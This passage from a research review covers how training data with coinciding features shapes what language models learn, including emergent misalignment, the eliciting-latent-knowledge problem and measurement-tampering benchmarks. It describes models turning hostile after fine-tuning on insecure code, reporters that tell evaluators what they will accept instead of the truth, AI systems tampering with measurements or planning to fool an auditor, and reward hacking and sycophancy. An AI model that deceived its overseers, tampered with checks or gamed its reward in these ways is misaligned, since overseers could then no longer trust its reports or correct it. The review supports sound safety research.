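In one study, researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base model, which they estimated had been trained on about 30 billion words. For a fair comparison, they checked whether each model could learn each feature when the labels depended on that feature alone. Most models could, including many with little pretraining, but those trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features.

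When the features coincided in training, however, models with up to a billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical features with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface ones. The models therefore learned to represent grammatical features long before they preferred to use them. Their preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models used grammar rather than sentence length, but they strongly preferred to classify by whether a sentence was in title case.

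RoBERTa-base also differed from the other models in its pretraining sources and, in some cases, its size, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning data with examples that fit only the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on a billion words began to favour grammar at between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. More pretraining therefore reduced the contrary evidence a model needed, even when it wasn't enough to change which feature the model chose by default.

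Later results suggest that the amount of text is less decisive. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a 2023 competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, which used some of the same ambiguous tasks. ELC-BERT, a BERT variant that learns how much each layer should use from the layers before it, scored 0.47 after training on that much text. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.26, and RoBERTa-base scored 0.24. These scores are averages that appear to include unambiguous tasks, so they are more useful for ranking models than for measuring a preference. Still, Llama 2 scored only slightly higher than RoBERTa-base despite training on far more text, and ELC-BERT's change of architecture seems to have made up for a great deal of pretraining.

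The mix of training data can matter as much as its quantity. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied small transformers trained to turn statements such as "My dog will eat" into questions such as "Will my dog eat?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the correct rule in English. The rules give different results for "My dog that has barked will eat", where only the main-clause rule produces "Will my dog that has barked eat?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but the other sentences influenced which one the models learned. Sentences with a clause embedded in the middle encouraged the main-clause rule, while sentences with a clause at the end encouraged the simpler first-auxiliary rule.

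*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated this task with 80 random seeds for each combination of model size and data mix. The results were bimodal, with some copies mostly following the correct rule and others mostly failing to. If half the copies score near 100% and half near 0%, the average is 50%, though no copy scores near that. Changing the data mix can change the probability that a model learns a rule, while the seed determines whether a particular copy learns it. Warstadt and colleagues had only three models for each amount of pretraining and one RoBERTa-base, too few to show how often copies split this way in their experiment.

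### Extractability after pretraining

Pretraining could influence which feature a model relies on by making some features easier to use than others. Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They rewarded the model for writing a positive continuation of a film review when the prompt had a target feature, and a negative one when it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above six out of ten, which coincided with a second feature, the word "review" before the rating.

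Cruz and colleagues measured how *extractable* each feature was by its minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the inputs. This number is small when a simple classifier can quickly learn to find the feature in the pretrained model's representations. The measure resembles the compression account of simplicity bias, except that it starts from a pretrained model. When the two features coincided perfectly in training, GPT-2 earned more reward on cases where the features separated if the task's target feature was relatively easy to extract.

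The amount of contrary evidence the model needed also depended on extractability. Cruz and colleagues added prompts that had the second feature without the target. In a task about the words "film" and "movie", a 1% share of these prompts was enough for the model to earn high reward on new prompts of that kind. The share needed was 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that involved counting blank spaces.

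The extra evidence often didn't help on prompts with only the target feature, which never appeared in training. One possible reason is that examples with only the second feature rule out "follow the second feature" and "follow either", but not "follow the target" or "require both" (see the table of four rules at the beginning). Warstadt and colleagues also included examples with only the target feature, which rule out "require both".

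These results may also explain why models with little pretraining could represent grammar without preferring it. A model can learn either of two features equally well when only that feature predicts the label, but need many more examples for one than for the other. More pretraining might narrow that gap without changing the final accuracy on either feature. Warstadt and colleagues didn't measure extractability this way, so the link is a conjecture. Cruz and colleagues compared different tasks, not different amounts of pretraining, and they excluded training runs that failed to learn the basic task.

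The earlier example of a network with a separate chain of two weights for each feature also shows how pretraining could speed up the learning of one feature. Gradient descent changes the product of a chain's weights, *u* and *v*, at a speed proportional to *u*² + *v*². If pretraining has left both weights at 1 for one feature and at 0.03 for another, fine-tuning will initially learn about the first feature roughly a thousand times faster for the same error. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analysed networks of this kind and found that the relative size of the starting weights in different layers matters too. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let a network reuse and refine its pretrained features, which helped when the new task needed only some of them.

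Larger models can still learn coincidences from their fine-tuning data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the Tülu 3 language models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share supervised fine-tuning data. All three learned to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and to leave out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed these patterns most consistently. This is evidence about model size more than about the amount of pretraining.

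### Earlier training that shows its effect later

In the projection model, the value an agent learned for a feature in one stage fades only if a later goal involves that feature. Language models can forget more readily. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on one kind of text and then another, such as English followed by German or computer code. Some models forgot much of the first kind when the later stage contained no signal to preserve it. But even a weak signal could stop a model from learning the later data properly, although that data made up the majority and the model had enough capacity for it. The maze agents showed a similar inhibition, but they kept their first-stage values without any such signal.

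The effect of early data can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on general web text, then on music-related data, and finally on a collection of instruction tasks. Some of the models had already seen part of the music data during the first stage. Models with and without this early exposure performed about equally well after the second stage but differed substantially after the third, when those with early exposure often did better. These experiments measured prediction error rather than a choice between two features, but they show that models can perform equally well after one stage of training and still respond differently to the next. Testing a model only after the stage meant to teach it something can therefore miss the effect of earlier data.

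## What language models learn from fine-tuning data that fits several traits

Unlike the maze agents, a language model starts fine-tuning with concepts of languages, tones of voice, historical periods and kinds of people, because it needed them to predict ordinary text. A few thousand more examples probably add few new concepts. They mostly change which concepts the model uses, and when.

Each response in a language model's fine-tuning data has several *traits*, or tendencies in how the model responds. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then showed both traits on unrelated prompts. Image classifiers and maze agents had to choose between features of their input. For example, an agent can't go to the black cross and the red ring at the same time. A language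 model can write in Spanish and in capitals at once, so it doesn't have to choose. The training data still doesn't show whether the traits belong only to maths problems, or whether they are signs of some broader trait.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent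 misalignment*.

Every answer in the training data fits both "write flawed code" and "be malicious towards the user". Asking the model how to make money quickly separates the two, because a model that has learned only to write flawed code should answer normally.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also tested other models, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

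Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can have the same effect as fine-tuning on flawed code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each incorrect set made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching correct sets did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

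### The same code for a teaching purpose

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and test again.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Flawed code, without a warning | Yes |
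| Secure | The same help | Sound code | No |
| Teaching | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code as in the first row | No |

The first and third datasets teach the model to write the same code. If practice at writing flawed code were enough to make a model hostile, both should have done so. Betley and colleagues suggested that a stated purpose lets the model explain the code without assuming that the assistant means harm. Tan and colleagues call this "explaining away" the malice. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait.

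Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on the control data can also give misaligned answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this teaching data with seven random seeds, and the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then wrapped the same questions in text that resembled the training requests. This text mentioned preparing materials for a class and said the answer would contain no intentional errors. Misaligned answers rose to 7.1% on average, and to much more on some questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the wrapping alone did not cause the increase.

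The stated purpose did not prevent GPT-4.1 from learning some hostility, but the model seems to have tied it to requests that look like the training requests. This resembles the "A and B" rule from the maze example, in which an agent responds only when both features are present. GPT-4o, however, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the wrapping and 0.4% in a format that resembled a coding task, so the original interpretation may be nearly right for that model.

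### Old bird names

A broad change need not involve anything harmful. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) reports several other cases. In one, a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even when the subject was not birds.

The training data fits "use old names for birds" and "it is the 19th century" equally well, because a writer of that time would have used those names. Asking the model what year it is separates the two. Someone who found a page of such names in a library might also conclude that the page was old, and a model that predicts text would be expected to have learned the same connection. Learning the broader trait is therefore not a mistake in the way that relying on a hospital's ink marks is.

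*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that people are not good at predicting such effects from the data. Machine-learning researchers tried to predict which behaviour each of 64 datasets would produce, and were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so people may do better on ordinary data.

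Ye and colleagues also cite a case involving a commercial model, in which data meant to teach business skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made it more dishonest. *Chunky Post-Training* reports less serious effects in several commercial models, which applied trained behaviours in the wrong contexts. In one category, involving code, an automated search for such errors succeeded in 32% of its attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and in none on GPT-5.1. These are the search's success rates, not error rates in normal use.

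### Why the broad trait often wins

Wang and colleagues attribute the broad change to *personas*, simulated characters with consistent traits. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, including villains and people who give bad advice for comic effect. Strengthening one of these personas makes flawed code or incorrect advice more probable, so it reduces the training loss. The model also acquires the persona's other behaviour.

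To test this, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared the activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million directions, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active on their test questions, then adjusted each one to see whether it changed the answers. The most influential direction was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. (Concept ablation, which blocks chosen directions during fine-tuning, relies on the same idea.)

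Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these directions and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This makes pretraining a plausible source of the personas, although removing such stories from the training data would test this more directly.

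A calculation that treats the model as a mixture of characters shows why the user's stated purpose could matter. Each training example multiplies a character's weight by the probability that the character would have written that answer. In this example, a malicious character starts with a thousandth of a helpful character's weight. When a user wants working code, the malicious character writes flawed code half the time and the helpful one does so one time in a hundred. Each flawed answer multiplies the ratio of malicious to helpful weight by 50, so after two answers the malicious character has 2.5 times the helpful one's weight. If the user instead asks for flawed code for a class, both characters might write it half the time, and the ratio would stay at a thousandth. Real fine-tuning changes a model far more gradually, and a network doesn't store a list of characters, but the calculation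 illustrates the logic of explaining away.

A third character, who is helpful except when writing code, would also fit the insecure data. Pretraining text presumably contains fewer people like this, so the character would start with less weight than the malicious one. If both write flawed code equally reliably, further examples multiply their weights by the same amount, and the ratio between them stays the same. The compression account of simplicity bias also implies that more examples would not favor the narrower rule, because it predicts the data no better than the broader one.

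Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the broad and narrow solutions inside the network on two measures, which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises as efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it reaches a lower training loss for a weight change of a given size, and more stable if small disturbances to the weights raise the loss less. The broad solution did better on both, and Soligo and colleagues concluded that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one task.

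The two-feature linear model shows how the broad solution can be both more efficient and more stable. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise a "malice" score to 1 on every training prompt. Each prompt has two features: it is a request (strength 1) and it is about code (strength 0.5). The purely broad solution puts a weight of 1 on the first feature. The purely narrow solution needs a weight of 2 on the second, so it is less efficient. It is also less stable, because a disturbance proportional to the size of the weights is twice as large. Gradient descent from zero ends with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, which gives requests unrelated to code a score of 0.8. If the code feature had strength 2 instead, the narrow solution would need the smaller weight, and unrelated requests would score only 0.2. The broad solution therefore has an advantage only when the feature specific to the narrow task is weaker than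 the general one.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules, but found no run that had learned the advice at least as well as another while being clearly less misaligned elsewhere. The apparent differences shrank as they tested more questions. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but the experiment covered one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a fairly mild intervention.

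Schreiber and Goldstein's results fit less easily with the idea that the narrow solution is harder to learn. They saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. In the runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had on average acquired 93% of the coding skill before the misalignment became detectable. If the broad solution is easier to learn, it should appear at least as early as the skill. One possible answer is that efficiency and stability describe the solutions that training ends with, not the steps that lead to them. Another is that the broad trait was already growing but was too weak to detect. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they varied the proportion of flawed examples. With only 5% flawed data, the toxic persona direction became noticeably more active, while the misalignment score was still zero.

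The order also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned only 38.6% of the task on average. The test questions were about harm and safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code, so some of this early misalignment may be ordinary learning of the task.

### Whether these are cases of coinciding features

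The teaching control is the best evidence for this. It keeps the flawed code but changes the purpose, and the broad effect mostly disappears. The comparison is imperfect because stating a purpose also changes the wording of the request, and GPT-4.1 evidently learned something from that wording.

A model that had adopted "be malicious" as its criterion should be malicious nearly all the time, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered 94% of the preselected questions without misalignment. A partial effect would be expected if, as in the linear example, training splits the weight between a broad feature and a narrow one. Misalignment should then be more common on prompts that resemble the training data.

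In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in a model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer, so the correlation is probably weaker for single prompts. Zhang and colleagues used single prompts and could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in the prompts' scores from activations before fine-tuning.

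Li and colleagues regard their result as evidence against the persona account. When they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, its malice didn't depend on distance in this way. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. If the models had simply inferred malice from the content, the format should not have mattered so much. But the results don't rule out personas, because fine-tuning could strengthen a persona and also tie it to certain kinds of prompt. The results with wrapped questions suggest that this happened in GPT-4.1.

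Misalignment is harder to explain when the training data is harmless. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also became misaligned. Models trained on popular tastes did not. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports misaligned answers in 5.88% of coherent responses after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Liking bad recorder music isn't malicious, so "be malicious" can't also describe this data, as it can sabotaged code. A looser trait, such as "don't behave like a normal assistant", would fit, but such a trait can always be found afterwards, which makes the explanation difficult to refute.

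The same ambiguous data also affects some models more than others. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one. Larger models were generally more affected. Perhaps smaller models don't associate security flaws with an intention to harm, in which case the two traits would not coincide for them. Other data does affect smaller models, however. All 12 of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical advice became misaligned, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

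*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding the model's earlier safety training. On this view, the data need not suggest malice. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, as models that behaved better before fine-tuning deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion can't be the whole cause.

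Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe the cause as contested, partly because supporters of each account have used different models, data and tests. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment sometimes differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often wrote about control or violating privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice more often gave harmful advice. The word "malicious" therefore covers several traits, and the data seems to affect which of them a model acquires.

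Researchers may not have had some of the relevant features in mind. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model with just 120 examples of secure code, which would make sense if fine-tuning had only changed which existing persona the model used. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to restore good behaviour almost at once, but traced most of that effect to the length of the responses. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, the researchers could again push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

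## When the two features are the truth and what an evaluator accepts

The experimenters in the previous sections usually knew the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues knew which birds were waterbirds, so they could count how often a network followed the background instead of the bird. Developers who train a language model on people's judgements of its answers may not have a reliable answer key. Wherever those judgements are correct, the model earns the same reward whether its rule is to answer truthfully or to give the answer the evaluator would accept. The two rules separate on questions the evaluator can't check, where the evaluator also can't tell which rule the model is following.

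Exceptions in the training data have the opposite effect when an evaluator supplies the labels. The 240 mismatched images in Waterbirds had correct labels, so each one counted against the background rule. Truth and an evaluator's approval disagree only where the evaluator has mislabelled something, so these exceptions can push a model only towards the proxy, approval.

### The diamond and the camera

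*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described and named this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it has inferred about things people can't observe. The paper's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people.

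Some sequences produce good footage by tampering with the camera. A model that predicts this footage accurately must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple situations where they are confident of the answer.

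At least two kinds of reporter fit this training data equally well. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, for example, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel even one training example in a predictable way, the simulator fits the data better.

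Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample, such as the simulator. They don't claim that training would produce it.

### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. Its main example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. These measurements are *observable* for the AI because it receives them as input. Sunshine is *latent* because it influences the measurements but is not one of them. The developers see the same measurements, so sunshine is latent for them too, and the reward they give cannot depend on it directly.

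Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. A truthful answer matches the facts, while an honest answer gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Formally, the answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if

Pr<sub>*A*</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr<sub>*A*</sub>(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′,

where *o* is what the agent observes and Pr<sub>*A*</sub> is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 70%, "sunny" is an honest answer even if the day was cloudy. Under some technical assumptions, Friedl and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable way to encourage honesty, at least in the situations that training covers.

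Friedl and colleagues also consider a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. Suppose the evaluator trusts the gauge, while the agent has learned of the fault and infers from the other measurements that it is windy.

| Situation | Evaluator accepts | Honest agent | Agent that simulates the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge works and shows wind | "windy" | "windy" | "windy" |
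| Gauge works and shows no wind | "calm" | "calm" | "calm" |
| Gauge has jammed on a windy day | "calm" | "windy" | "calm" |

If training includes only the first two situations, it rewards both agents equally. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*, meaning that two different objectives have the same optimal behaviour in every training situation.

Their impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training method could output any agent that behaves optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may fail to output an honest agent and instead output one that simulates the evaluator.

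The proof compares two objectives. One rewards the answer that is most probably true given what the agent observes, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator believes. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. An agent that behaves optimally for the second objective in every situation is therefore also optimal for the first throughout training, and the method could output it. But when the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains fully competent at matching the evaluator.

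A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are predictable, every agent that earns the maximum reward must simulate the evaluator. Suppose the gauge jams on 1% of training days, all of them windy, and on those days the evaluator always accepts "calm". An agent that recognises the fault can earn the full reward by answering "calm", while an honest agent earns only 99% of it. If the evaluator instead made mistakes on a random 1% of days, the agent couldn't predict them, and the true answer would still be the best one. Real training is slow to learn from rare exceptions, which would help here because the exceptions favour the proxy.

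### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The conclusion follows quickly from their assumption of indifference between all agents that behave optimally in training. The more informative finding is that these agents always include one that simulates the evaluator, even when the feedback is perfect. Feedback on behaviour therefore can't guarantee honesty by itself, but honest agents might still be the usual result.

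A known inductive bias towards honest answers would give a reason to expect a model to learn the truth rather than what an evaluator accepts. It is unclear which way the bias goes in practice. A direct translator can use what the predictor has already computed, which should make it easier to learn. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, the translation may be complicated, and a simulator of human judgement may be simpler.

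Designers could try to create a suitable bias by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses this approach. The reward could depend, for example, on how much the answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. However, a reporter could exploit this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to describe, from those a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being honest.

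There is some indirect evidence that models can ignore an evaluator's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weak models' errors but copied others. Discussing these experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest that models are more likely to copy errors that follow a simple pattern, such as a preference for agreement. This fits the second theorem's distinction between mistakes an agent can predict and ones it can't.

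The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. Two agents that behave identically in training can compute their answers differently, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to give feedback on this difference. Their framework assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. If they don't, it may not be clear what an honest answer to a human question would be.

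### Language models that give wrong answers for Bob

Researchers can test whether a model still represents the truth when its answers don't follow it by training the model to give wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so with Bob in the prompt the model should accept 23 + 45 = 78 and reject 23 + 45 = 68.

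Mallen and colleagues then trained linear *probes*, which are decoders like those in the image-classifier experiments, to predict the correct answer from the model's activations on Alice prompts, and tested them on Bob prompts. On Alice prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to predict either one, and only Bob prompts can show which it learned.

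Most probes followed the truth, especially in the middle layers of the network. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe on how well it ranked true statements above false ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's errors and one that had learned Alice's correct answers. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best method recovered 75% of the gap and scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. In later layers, probes sometimes predicted the model's output instead of the truth, so which feature a probe found depended partly on the layer.

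These results are encouraging, but the set-up favours the probes. Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever Alice was in the prompt, so training encouraged every model to keep a usable representation of the truth. A model trained only on an evaluator's verdicts might not have one. The experiment also doesn't show which rule a model would adopt by itself, because Mallen and colleagues trained each model on both rules and used a name in the prompt to switch between them.

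Another approach is to detect unusual activity inside the model without working out the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new examples lay from the usual pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95. In a larger follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

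Some methods look for the truth without labels, which would avoid copying an evaluator's mistakes. Contrast-consistent search, for example, looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Many features besides truth have this property. For instance, a character in the prompt who agrees with a statement presumably disagrees with its negation. When Mallen and colleagues trained this method on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the examples, including Bob's.

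*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on data with other prominent features. One dataset contained political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods picked out political leaning instead. In a set of maths problems, a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and this made the methods worse at identifying the correct one. Combining methods helped only partly, and no method was reliable across the tests. Availability can therefore affect the tools researchers use to find the truth in a model, as well as the model itself.

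### Measurement tampering

Developers often replace a human evaluator with automatic checks. Suppose a program should add two numbers, and the checks are that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A program that doubles the first number and ignores the second passes both. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses this example in one of four datasets designed to separate good measurements from good outcomes. The datasets were motivated by concern about measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good.

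Another of their datasets is a version of the diamond problem in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, and then a robber and a protector take actions that may remove it or interfere with three measurements. These test whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has changed the code so that the other two measurements always pass. Roger and colleagues call a case like this, where all three measurements pass but the diamond is gone, a *fake positive*.

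The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives, but the training labels didn't distinguish the two. The task was to give real positives higher scores than fake ones. A model trained on the trusted programs could learn to predict either whether the diamond was present or whether all three checks would pass, because the two always coincided there.

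One of the better methods used cases in which the measurements disagreed. If a program passes the hardness check but fails the other two, someone has probably interfered with at least one part of the vault. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, expecting successful tampering to leave similar traces in the model's activations. On the diamond data, this method and three others beat simple baselines. The paper's main text and a summary table give opposite assessments of how close these methods came to a model trained on the true labels.

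The methods did worse on the other datasets. One contained stories written by GPT-4 about an AI system that had a profit target and sometimes planned to fool the auditor instead of earning the money. Probing for tampering did best on these stories but was far from perfect. Some methods that relied on the trusted examples did worse than chance, so they tended to rate successful deception above real success. On the dataset of programs with test cases, no method closed much of the gap to a model trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so these results don't show how often a trained system would tamper with measurements, or whether its tampering would leave the same traces.

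### Separation caused by optimisation

Truth and approval can separate when a model meets a new situation, as in the cases so far, but also when training changes the answers the model produces. Developers often train a *reward model* to score answers based on people's ratings, then train a language model to earn high scores from it. The reward model faces the same ambiguity as any other classifier. If the better answers in the rating data are also longer, or agree with the user more often, it may reward length or agreement as well as quality.

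Even a small weight on a proxy can matter a lot. Suppose a reward model gives quality a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.2, as the two-feature linear model did for features of strength 2 and 1. It will rank ordinary answers well, because quality and length usually go together. But suppose adding a unit of quality requires ten times as much change to the language model as adding a unit of length. A change large enough to add one unit of length raises the score by 0.2, while a change of the same size that improves quality raises it by only 0.08. Training will mostly make the answers longer, and they will soon differ from the answers in which length indicated quality.

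Searching harder can have a similar effect in the vault. Suppose that one plan in ten million protects the diamond from a skilled thief, while one in a million makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens. A search of a thousand plans will almost certainly find neither kind. A search of ten million will find about ten plans that fool the camera and one that works, and the footage won't show which is which. Christiano and colleagues want honest answers from the predictor so that evaluators could reject the ten plans without understanding how they work.

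In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. As they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score for those answers first rose and then fell. When they optimised by picking whichever of several answers the small model rated highest, the large model's score roughly followed *d*(*α* − *βd*), which peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original distribution, and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. Canavan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing to human evaluators without making them more accurate.

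Harris and colleagues tested a reward designed to give credit for agreeing with the user. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether it was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 to represent less or more suggestible evaluators. If the user was right, the model received at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing.

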